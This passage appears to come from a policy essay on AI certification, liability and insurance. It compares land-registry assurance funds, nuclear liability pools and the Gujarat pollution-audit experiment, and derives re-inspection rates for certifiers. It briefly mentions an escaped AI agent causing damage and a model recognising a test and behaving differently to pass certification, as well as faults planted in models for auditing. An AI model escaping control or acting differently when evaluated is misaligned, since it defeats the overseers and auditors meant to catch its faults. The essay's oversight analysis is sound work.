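People who use a Torrens registry pay for its assurance fund through a small charge on their transactions. People can claim on the fund if they lost land because the register is conclusive, as Mr Frazer did, or lost money because of a registry error, such as an official leaving a mortgage off a search result. Claimants don't need to have paid into the fund. For example, if the registry brings a farm into the system and overlooks a neighbour's interest in it, the neighbour can claim without ever having dealt with the registry.

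Getting compensation can be difficult. In the early 2000s, South Australia, Western Australia, Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory still required most claimants to sue the wrongdoer first, unless suing was pointless, for example because the wrongdoer had died or gone bankrupt. The fund generally didn't repay the cost of that lawsuit, and the time limit for claiming from the fund could run out in the meantime. In *Registrar-General v Harris* (1998), a New South Wales case, the registrar argued unsuccessfully that a claimant had to sue a man who couldn't pay his debts, because no court had declared him bankrupt. In England and Wales, by contrast, the registrar compensates the victim first and may then recover the money from whoever caused the loss.

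All these schemes exclude some losses. A claimant's own fraud defeats the claim, and in England carelessness reduces it. Funds often don't pay for rights that bind the land without appearing on the register, such as unpaid local taxes. In 2000 New South Wales also excluded losses caused by a solicitor that the solicitor's insurer should cover. The state's Law Reform Commission had advised against excluding victims of their own solicitors, since ordinary people can't judge whether a solicitor is honest. It wanted the fund to pay them and then claim the money back from the solicitor.

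An earlier New South Wales case supports the Commission. In *Mayer v Coe* (1968), Mrs Mayer's solicitor registered a forged mortgage of her land and absconded. She claimed against the registrar and lost, and the registrar later suggested she might have won under the next section of the Act. She seems to have received no compensation.

The sums are small compared with the business. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) reports 86 fraudulent applications among the more than 4.4 million that the registry received in 2024–25. The registry made four payments for fraud and forgery that year, totalling £398,964, according to Today's Conveyancer. That is about £100,000 a claim, or 9 pence for each application. (Some of the frauds may date from earlier years, since they take time to come to light, and the total leaves out compensation for the registry's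 own mistakes.)

A registry that pays for its errors can also work out which checks are worth making. McCormack describes how Hennepin County, Minnesota, made its Torrens registry pay for itself, partly by choosing not to check documents for forgery. This is a sensible saving if forgeries are rare and the fund compensates the victims, but it is alarming if the fund leaves them uncompensated.

### California's fund, and registers without one

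American writers on land law often say that a single court judgment in the 1930s emptied California's Torrens fund. They usually cite *Gill v. Johnson* (1937) and give few details, but the story is plausible. Under American Torrens laws, owners typically paid a one-time fee of 0.1% of their land's value when they first registered it. At that rate, a fund needs fees from 1,000 average parcels to cover the complete loss of one, and from more if the lost parcel is worth more than average. Registration was voluntary in California and never became popular, so the fund was small. Unless the state promises to make up a shortfall, one large claim can leave nothing for later claimants.

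McCormack mostly blames the failure of Torrens registration in most of America on the inertia of the existing recording offices, along with the cost of first registration and of running the system. A weak fund probably wasn't the main reason. Illinois backed Cook County's fund with the county's assets and credit, but the system there still failed after 91 years. McCormack thinks the government didn't give it enough resources.

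The registration statutes of some countries, including Germany, Austria, Israel and Malaysia, provide no indemnity fund. Germany can manage without one partly because a notary checks each sale and the state is liable when its officials neglect their duties. Malaysia, which has a Torrens register, had more trouble. In *Adorna Properties v Boonsom Boonyanit* (2001), an impostor had sold a Thai woman's land in Penang to a property company. Malaysia's highest court let the company keep the land, and she had no fund to claim on. Lawyers criticised the decision for years, and the same court overruled it in *Tan Ying Hong v Tan Sian San* (2010), so a forged transfer no longer protects the first buyer. The judges were interpreting the statute, but a harsh rule about who keeps the land is easier to accept when the person who loses it is compensated.

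### Ten thousand titles and ten thousand users

Suppose a fund covers 10,000 titles. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of producing a $500,000 claim, and the claims have nothing to do with one another. The fund should expect one claim a year, costing $500,000. The chance of exactly *k* claims in a year is very nearly

*e*⁻¹ / *k*!

which statisticians call a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. About 37% of years bring no claims and another 37% bring one. More than five claims arise in only about 6 years in 10,000. If the fund starts each year with $2.5 million, or $250 per title, it can pay everybody in full in all the other years.

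Now suppose 10,000 businesses use the same AI model. Each again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $500,000 in a given year, but this time one flaw in the model causes all the losses, so they happen together or not at all. The expected cost is the same:

10,000 × $500,000 × 1/10,000 = $500,000 a year

But the entire $5 billion loss falls in one year out of 10,000. The $2.5 million that made the land fund safe would pay each business $250. Ignoring interest, a fund that saved $500,000 a year would need 10,000 years to collect $5 billion.

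Adding members lowers the amount the land fund needs per title. With a million titles, it would average 100 claims a year, and about $67 per title would give the same protection that $250 gave before. If a million businesses used the one model, the bad year would cost $500 billion, so their fund would still need $500,000 per business.

Real AI losses will usually fall somewhere between these extremes, since one flaw may hurt some users and spare others. But even a little dependence matters. If *n* users each have a chance *p* of losing *L*, and the correlation between any two users' losses is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total, a measure of how much it varies from year to year, is

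*L* × √(*np*(1 − *p*)) × √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With the figures above, this is about $500,000 when *ρ* is 0 and $50 million when *ρ* is 1. Even a *ρ* of 0.01 raises it to about $5 million, ten times the figure for independent losses.

An insurer can reduce the problem by spreading its policies over many models, much as it would avoid insuring every house on one flood plain. If the 10,000 businesses used 100 unrelated models, with 100 businesses on each, one model's failure would cost $50 million and happen about once a century. This is manageable, but many products are built on a few companies' models. The certifier can be a common cause too, if it used the same faulty test for all 100. (Land has the same weakness. The Native Land Court's poor work damaged many Māori titles at once.)

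### AI insurance and its exclusions in late 2026

Some insurers cover AI. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) notes that the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Lloyd's underwriters now back policies against losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers cover AI-caused security failures and fraud that uses faked voices or video.

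A few of these policies depend on an assessment. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, arranges insurance for AI agents. Armilla, a Canadian company whose policies Lloyd's insurers have backed since 2025, tests a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse than it did in the tests. This is close to a certificate backed by insurance, but it protects the business that bought the policy. An injured outsider may have to sue that business to get any of the money.

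Other insurers have been excluding AI from their ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its policies for directors and professionals, which rules out claims arising from almost any use of AI. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, explained in 2025 that insurers could pay for a $400 million loss at one company, but not for one AI provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

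So insurers will sell limited cover for AI risks they have assessed, but they are increasingly unwilling to cover AI under policies that weren't written with it in mind. This could leave a hospital without cover for a patient's injury if its general policy excludes AI and ChestReader's vendor is insured only for refunds to customers. Before relying on a certificate, the hospital should ask which policy would pay an injured patient, up to what amount, and whether that policy has an AI exclusion. If the exclusion applies only to "generative" AI, whether it includes ChestReader, which labels images, could depend on how the policy defines the term.

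### A public backstop on the nuclear model

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies wanted to build reactors and no insurer would cover the worst accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Under the act, the operator of a large reactor now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other large reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, this makes about $16 billion available. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do if the damage exceeds it. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove that anybody was careless.

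Weil suggests something similar for AI, with every frontier developer paying a share of the damage from a catastrophe that one of them causes. Each would then have a reason to care how careful its rivals are. But far fewer companies would share the bill than in the nuclear industry, since only about five fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. To match the nuclear industry's $16 billion, each would owe about $3.2 billion, which they could probably afford. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. For an AI disaster on that scale, each company would owe $3.2 trillion, which none of them could pay. The disaster might also ruin the other four companies' businesses just when they had to pay.

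For losses too large for private money to cover, Weil points to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the cost of extreme terrorist losses, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Congress could choose a different limit for AI. Free government coverage would subsidize the riskiest developers, so the government would need to charge for it, and charge more for models that are harder to evaluate.

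Weil would also let courts award punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an escaped agent does $10,000 of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, which nobody could have paid. An award of $100 million would make the developer pay for that risk while it still has the money. But a court would have to estimate that probability, and the two sides' experts could easily differ by a factor of 100.

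### The FRONTIER Act's immunity for certifiers

Nuclear operators got a limit on their liability, and victims got a pool of money. The FRONTIER Act would go further for certifiers of the most powerful models and provide no pool. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a licensed IVO would be immune from all federal and state claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed actually materialises. The one exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries that the IVO caused by "willful misconduct". Even then, the victim or the family would face several obstacles:

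- They would have to prove both the misconduct and the causal link by clear and convincing evidence.
- The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.
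- An IVO that acted consistently with its duties under the bill and with the government's rules and guidance could not, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct.
- They couldn't demand documents from the IVO until it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court had ruled on any such request.

The last of these is particularly awkward, because the evidence of what the IVO knew would mostly be in its own files.

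The immunity has some strange results. Since the exception covers only death and serious physical injury, a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue an IVO that had deliberately lied about the model. Because the bill's casualty threshold for a catastrophe is 50, a careless IVO might be liable for an incident that injured 45 people but not for one that injured 55.

The sponsors haven't said much about why certifiers need immunity. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) doesn't mention it, although the bill's earlier discussion draft already had a liability shield for IVOs, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted. But there is a reasonable case for it. Suppose an IVO charges $5 million a year to assess a developer, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $10 billion lawsuit after a catastrophe. Its expected liability is $10 million a year,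 twice its fee. No insurer is likely to cover this, so careful firms might refuse the work and leave it to firms with nothing to lose. After a catastrophe, the victims would sue everyone involved with the model, and a jury that knew the outcome might find carelessness in a good assessment. IVOs that expected this would fill their reports with disclaimers, and the government would learn less from them.

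Supporters can add that an IVO has other reasons to be careful. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that IVOs would compete on their track records and that the government could revoke the licence of one that did biased or shoddy work. The developer would get no immunity either, so victims could still sue it.

These replies are weakest when the harm is greatest, because the developer may then be bankrupt. Losing its licence would punish the IVO but wouldn't compensate the victims, and the IVO's owners would keep the fees they had earned. Even a careless IVO would owe the victims nothing.

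Betsy Grey, a law professor, lists several precedents for immunity, in which legislatures have removed or limited ordinary injury claims, including claims against gun makers and against airlines after the September 11 attacks. But when Congress limited the airlines' liability, it also set up a compensation fund, which paid about $7 billion to victims and their families. The 2005 law on emergency medical products also came with a compensation programme, though it has rejected most of the COVID-19 claims it has decided. The FRONTIER Act copies that law's definition of willful misconduct but leaves out the compensation. Among these precedents, it most resembles the protection for gun makers, which came with no fund.

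The argument about ruinous lawsuits is a good reason to limit what an IVO can owe, but it doesn't show that the limit should be zero. If the IVO above were liable for carelessness up to $50 million, ten times its yearly fee, its expected liability at the same odds would be $50,000 a year. An insurer could plausibly cover that, and the IVO's owners would still have something to lose, especially if they paid the first few million dollars themselves. The victims of a $10 billion catastrophe would need another source of money whether the limit was zero or $50 million.

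### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would replace the IVO with an insurer. The government would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurers would do the checking or hire specialists to do it. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged a dangerous developer too little, and lose the customer if it charged too much. It would keep monitoring the developer after the policy starts, because its money stays at risk, and it could require the developer to fix problems as a condition of cover. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers can pay, and it could do both without knowing which models are safe.

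Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of electrical products. It began in Chicago in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, after the engineer William Merrill had inspected wiring at the World's Fair there. Fire insurers supported it because they were paying for fires started by electricity. UL built its reputation while it answered to these insurers, who lost money when it was wrong.

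Manufacturers pay for UL's tests today. Weil thinks this works despite the apparent conflict of interest, because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want a reliable mark. But many of the people an AI system could injure never chose it. ChestReader's patients fall in between, because the hospital chooses for them but may have to pay if it chooses badly.

The UL example is persuasive for losses that are frequent, moderate in size and mostly separate, which were the kind fire insurers knew best. But they also faced large fires that hit many policyholders at once. The Great Chicago Fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of fire insurers, and many policyholders received only part of what they were owed.

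Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion catastrophe, and its insurer can lose at most $1 billion. Society's expected loss is $50 million a year and the insurer's is $1 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and halves that chance would save society $25 million a year but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it.

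Weil accepts that, for risks this extreme, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal therefore requires insurers to publish their risk assessments, makes them liable for false ones, and keeps public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil adds that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and protection against model theft, also make a catastrophe less likely. This is probably true of containment, but it seems less true of a filter that stops a model from helping somebody make a biological weapon, because the filter would prevent hardly any everyday insurance claims.

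An insurer also cares only about losses its customer has to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, describe insurance as a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it. A presumption like the one in Ohio's HB 628 would defeat many patients' claims, and the insurer would then have little reason to look for the faults behind them.

A lack of loss data need not stop insurers from covering AI. Weil points out that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, by charging more where they were unsure. If they priced AI the same way, a developer could lower its premium by making its models easier to examine. Annual policies would let the insurer change the price as the technology changed, and a major event, such as a new training run or the public release of a model's weights, would require an immediate reassessment.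 But an insurer that finds AI too hard to understand can also exclude it, which is cheaper, and some have done so. The law would therefore have to require cover and define what it must include.

So an insurer would be a good verifier for a product like ChestReader, perhaps better than a certifier that the vendor pays. For a model that could cause a national disaster, the insurer's opinion is useful evidence about the ordinary risks, but someone else has to assess the risk of disaster.

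### What an AI indemnity would have to say

An indemnity for ChestReader's certificate could copy much from the land funds. It should pay patients as well as the hospitals that relied on the certificate. A voluntary policy for buyers would leave patients out, whereas land funds have always covered some people who never paid in. If a hospital used ChestReader on children when the certificate covered only adults, the indemnity could reduce or refuse the hospital's claim. It should still pay a child's claim, because the child had even less chance to judge the hospital's conduct than Mrs Mayer had to judge her solicitor's.

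The trigger is harder to write than it is for land. A register is either wrong about who owns a farm or it isn't. ChestReader's certificate might put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and a patient whose tumour it missed hasn't shown that the certificate was wrong, because the certificate allowed for some failures. Suppose an inspection later finds that the real rate is 1 in 200. Four out of five failures are then more than the certificate allowed, but nobody can tell which four. The fairest rule is probably to pay all the patients in full once an independent panel finds that the certificate was wrong, whether or not anyone was at fault. If the panel finds that it was right, the patients would still have their ordinary claims against the vendor and the hospital. (Paying for every missed tumour would be simpler, but that is insurance for the product itself and would cost more.)

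The trigger should also cover a certificate that was right when issued but became wrong later, if it was still on the public list when the patient was injured. Otherwise a certifier could save money by being slow to withdraw it.

The indemnity needs a cap, because no fund can promise unlimited money. It should set one limit for each person and another for all losses from a single flaw. If claims exceed the second limit, the fund should pay injured people before businesses, dividing the available money among the injured in proportion to their losses. Paying claims in the order they arrive would repeat what reportedly happened in California.

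The scheme needs access to enough money to cover the worst single flaw, not just an average year's claims. If the worst plausible flaw in ChestReader would injure 400 patients at $500,000 each, that means $200 million. The scheme doesn't have to keep all of this in the bank. The certifier might pay the first $5 million, which would give it a reason to be careful, and the fund might hold the next $20 million. Reinsurance and a right to collect more from all the certified vendors afterwards could supply the remaining $175 million. An insurance regulator should check every year that this money would still be available.

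The scheme should pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, as in England. A vendor that hid the flaw would repay the whole amount, and a careless certifier would repay its share. This works only if the law allows the scheme to recover from them. A fund that takes over a victim's claim normally gets no better rights than the victim had, so an immunity like the one in the FRONTIER Act would usually block the fund's claim too. Careful vendors would then have to cover losses caused by other people's carelessness.

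Finally, the indemnity should list the harms that money can't repair. For ChestReader, these would include death, permanent disability and the publication of patients' records. The fund should still pay for them, since a family that has lost a parent may need the money. But a hospital shouldn't treat that payment as a reason to skip an inspection, so it should set *R*, the recoverable amount in the inspection rule, to zero for these harms. In the earlier triage assistant example, the hospital's break-even chance for a fatal error would then stay at 3% instead of rising to 12%.

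## Checking the certifiers

A patient receives compensation only after ChestReader has missed the tumour. Preventing the injury requires making wrong certificates rarer, and most people who rely on certificates won't do that themselves. A small firm with $100,000 at stake saves money by filing its certificate unread, as do thousands of similar firms, but this is safe only if somebody else inspects the certifiers' work.

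An AI certifier is usually a business hired by the vendor whose product it checks, and the vendor can hire another certifier next year if this one rejects the product. A land registrar usually works for the state and doesn't lose a customer by rejecting a bad deed.

### Why a certifier has reason to be lenient

Certification standards can fall without bribery when vendors choose which laboratory to use. If one laboratory passes 95% of the products it examines and another passes 70%, a vendor with a doubtful product will choose the first, and so will some vendors with good products who don't want to risk failing. The strict laboratory then has to relax its standards or lose business. The average certificate becomes less reliable, though everyone involved may sincerely believe in their work.

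Small certifiers are the least able to resist pressure from the companies they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small enough to depend financially on the AI companies whose products they evaluate. Credit ratings provide some evidence that such dependence affects assessments. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

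A certifier's need to protect its reputation is the safeguard most often cited. It seems to have worked for Underwriters Laboratories, but it is probably weaker for a product like ChestReader. A toaster that catches fire damages its certifier's reputation quickly, whereas a tumour that ChestReader missed may come to light years later, and the hospital may never connect it with the certificate. The vendor also chooses the certifier, and a vendor with a weak product will prefer one known for leniency.

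Accounting has a well-documented case of certificates with little work behind them. Hundreds of public companies kept hiring BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, until May 2024. That month the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found that the firm's work on at least three-quarters of more than 1,500 company filings had failed to meet professional standards. Staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop auditing public companies, without admitting or denying the findings.

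### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, set up yearly outside audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules look strict. Audit teams need degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, must renew their certification every two years, and can lose it for a false report. An audit firm can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

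In practice, nobody trusted the reports. Factories said they paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 of the small and medium-sized factories that needed these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they chose about half of the factories at random for the new system and left the others in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

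1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got $700 per audit and the most accurate half got $1,050.

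Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just within it. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings in the old system were false passes. (The researchers picked these factories partly to cover auditors who worked under both systems, so the figure may be a little off for the whole market.)

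Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors joining the scheme don't explain the drop.

The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much factories vary), mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for some of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

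The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When it found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and they did nearly all the cleaning up. Factories slightly over the limit had little reason to change even when certificates improved, because the regulator was unlikely to act on them.

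Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per factory and brings benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced all four together. But reported pollution jumped when the pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped.

They argue that higher fees, checks and random assignment each depend on the others. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can pocket the extra money. If auditors are checked but factories still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And an auditor who is assigned at random but paid too little can't afford to take the measurements.

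### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same, and so are two warning signs. One is a price below the cost of the work. Even an audit at the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels costs $300,000 to $600,000, so a certifier that offers one for $50,000 is probably leaving something out. The other is a cluster of results that only just pass. If the pass mark for tools like ChestReader is 95% and one laboratory's products nearly all score between 95% and 96%, somebody should repeat a few of its tests. The cluster may have an innocent explanation, since a company can work on a product until it passes and then stop. Duflo and colleagues could rule out that explanation in Gujarat only because they had the colleges' readings.

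Repeating a test is harder for AI. The colleges used the auditors' methods at the same outlet a week or two later, but the vendor may have updated ChestReader by the time somebody re-inspects it. The inspector therefore needs a preserved copy of the certified version, and some new images in case the certifier's were flawed.

Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms each year for jobs that cost less than $1,000. Very few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and a random draw would achieve little if there were only three to choose from and one already advised a competitor. Auditors also need months to learn how a large developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated clients for longer than a year, and a fixed three-year term with no renewal might suit AI developers. Chatbots and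 X-ray readers are closer to the Gujarat case, because there are many of them and more laboratories could learn to test them.

The experiment also studied auditors who knew, or could easily have known, that their reports were false. An AI certifier may do everything properly and still be wrong because the model recognised the test. Better incentives would make the certifier try harder to prevent this, but no method for preventing it exists yet.

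### How many certificates to re-inspect

Gujarat's 20% was a reasonable choice, but there is a way to calculate the rate. Let

- *b* be what a certifier gains from a false pass, including the work it skips and the business it keeps;
- *r* be the chance that somebody re-inspects the certificate;
- *d* be the chance that the re-inspection detects the false pass;
- *F* be the penalty, including fines and the profits lost with a licence.

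A certifier that issues a false pass expects to lose *r* × *d* × *F*. The false pass doesn't pay if this is at least *b*, so

*r* ≥ *b* / (*d* × *F*)

If a false pass is worth $200,000, a re-inspection detects it 80% of the time and the penalty is $2 million, then *r* has to be at least 200,000 / (0.8 × 2,000,000), or 12.5%. One certificate in eight is enough. (This is the passenger's side of the ticket-inspection game.)

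The answer moves a lot with the inputs:

| What changes | Re-inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% |
| Re-inspection detects only 40% of false passes | 25% |
| The client is worth $1 million to the certifier | 62.5% |
| The certifier has only $250,000 to lose | 100% |
| The certifier would lose a licence worth $10 million | 2.5% |

No re-inspection rate can deter a certifier with less than $250,000 to lose, because it would still come out ahead on average even if re-inspection were certain. Requiring a minimum amount of capital, or a bond that the certifier would forfeit, would fix this. Immunity from lawsuits like that in the FRONTIER Act weakens deterrence because it removes victims' claims from *F*.

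Random assignment and central payment lower *b*. If the certifier's next job doesn't depend on the result, it gains only the money it saves by skipping work when it issues a false pass. If it saves $50,000, the rate falls to about 3%.

With Gujarat's figures, an auditor saved about $520 by inventing the readings. If there was a 20% chance of a repeat visit, and the visit always exposed the fraud, the penalty had to be at least $2,600, or nearly three audit fees, to deter it. The accuracy pay alone wasn't enough. An honest auditor in the top pay band kept about $530 of the $1,050 after paying for the measurements, while one who invented everything and landed in the bottom band kept the whole $700. Auditors presumably also feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme, or some simply preferred to do the job properly.

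The formula needs two corrections, the first of which is for false accusations. If re-inspection wrongly condemns an honest certificate with probability *a*, honest certifiers face a risk too, and only the difference between the two risks deters cheating. The condition becomes *r* ≥ *b* / ((*d* − *a*) × *F*). With *a* at 5%, the rate in the first example rises from 12.5% to 13.3%. The change is small, but a certifier that could lose its licence over a chance result should have the right to a second re-inspection.

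The other correction is for certifiers that cheat repeatedly. A single $2 million penalty for the whole firm is enough to deter one false pass but not ten. Ten false passes earn the firm $2 million, and at the rate of 12.5% there is a 65% chance that re-inspection catches at least one, so the expected penalty is only $1.3 million. BF Borgers's $14 million penalty came to $28,000 or less for each of the more than 500 filings in which, according to the SEC, the firm had falsely vouched for its own audits. The remedy is that once one false pass turns up, everything the certifier has signed is re-inspected and the firm is charged for each false pass found. In the example, this would raise the expected penalty to more than $10 million.

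Re-inspection at this rate is fairly cheap. If certifiers issue 400 certificates a year and each re-inspection costs $60,000, checking one in eight costs $3 million, or $7,500 per certificate issued. The draw should take place after the certifier has signed. The handful of companies that train the most advanced models would together get less than one re-inspection a year at this rate, so it makes more sense to re-inspect all their certificates.

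### Testing certifiers with planted faults

Re-inspectors can also be careless or dishonest. Duflo and colleagues worried that in the longer run the engineering colleges might collude with the auditors. A third layer of inspectors to watch the second would have the same problem.

A regulator could instead test the certifier with a deliberately faulty product. For example, it could train an X-ray reader to miss tumours in one corner of the image, have a cooperating company submit it as an ordinary product, and see whether the certifier passes it. The regulator could use the same product to test the re-inspector. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the worker reports it. They thought repeat visits were a good substitute in Gujarat, where pollution already varies at random. Faults are easier to plant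 in software than in a dye factory, and the AuditBench researchers have already planted them in language models.

Planting faults would also let a regulator estimate *d*, which is otherwise a guess. If certifiers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, the regulator can use 60% for faults of that kind. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. A certifier that recognised a planted product might also check it with unusual care, much as a model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

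### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for the most advanced models. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all their reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

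The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX will each form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first board committee meeting, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

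The order of the dates is a little odd, because each company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will presumably apply. The standards are also internal, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets them even if they are too weak.

Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, complains in a Fortune opinion piece, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), that the accord doesn't define independence. Desai writes that it leaves open who is qualified to do the assessments and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. One might even hire the firm that designed its controls. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule requiring it, but the complaint is correct. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent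 review of the auditors' work. The review could provide the re-inspection in the formula if it covered the evidence as well as the paperwork. Under the other two remedies, each company would still choose and pay its own auditor.

The accord sets no value for *r* in the formula, since nobody has agreed to re-inspect the auditors. *F* is small. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the companies face no penalty for missing the dates, and the accord doesn't appear to penalize a lenient auditor either. Leniency could damage the auditor's reputation, but only if outsiders learn what it did, and it reports to the client's board.

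This could improve. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's AI task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the SEC, which oversees FINRA, a similar body for stockbrokers. FINRA examines its members and can fine or expel them, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. An AI version with the same powers could assign auditors and re-inspect their work. If it only wrote standards that members could ignore, it would add little to the accord.

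### Registers and professional standards

California's AB 1405, which requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, would help with part of the problem. Nobody can draw a random sample of certificates without knowing who issues them, and an auditor that must be registered to work could lose its business if it were removed. But removal is only part of the penalty needed, and the state would still have to pay someone to re-inspect the audits. Vendors would also still choose their own auditors from the registry.

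The UK has concentrated on building a profession. In July 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examined the case for making it a profession. The government followed on September 3 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. The roadmap values the market at about £1 billion in 2024 and suggests it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to adopting AI. Independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of this market. The plan included a group to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need, along with an £11 million innovation fund. The Starmer government, which published the plan, left office in 2026, and because the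 plan is voluntary, it depends heavily on whether the next ministers support it.

Skill matters more in auditing AI than in auditing smokestacks, because even an honest auditor will miss things if they can't get a model to show what it can do. But qualifications weren't enough in Gujarat. Auditors there already had degrees and a certification they could lose, and 29% of their readings were still false passes. The firms that worked under both systems had the same qualifications in each. A code of ethics relies on people to resist an incentive, and in Gujarat changing the incentive worked much better.

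A growing certification market isn't necessarily a good sign. If vendors choose their certifiers, having more certifiers makes it easier to find a lenient one. A government that wants the industry to grow should therefore want re-inspection to increase with it.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish the results, but hardly anybody checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites this law as an audit rule that seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour. It also warns that badly designed outside assessments could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people.

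The New York law leaves employers a lot of room to decide that it doesn't cover them. Researchers led by Lucas Wright looked at 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, since an employer that uses no covered tool, or thinks its tool is exempt, has nothing to publish.

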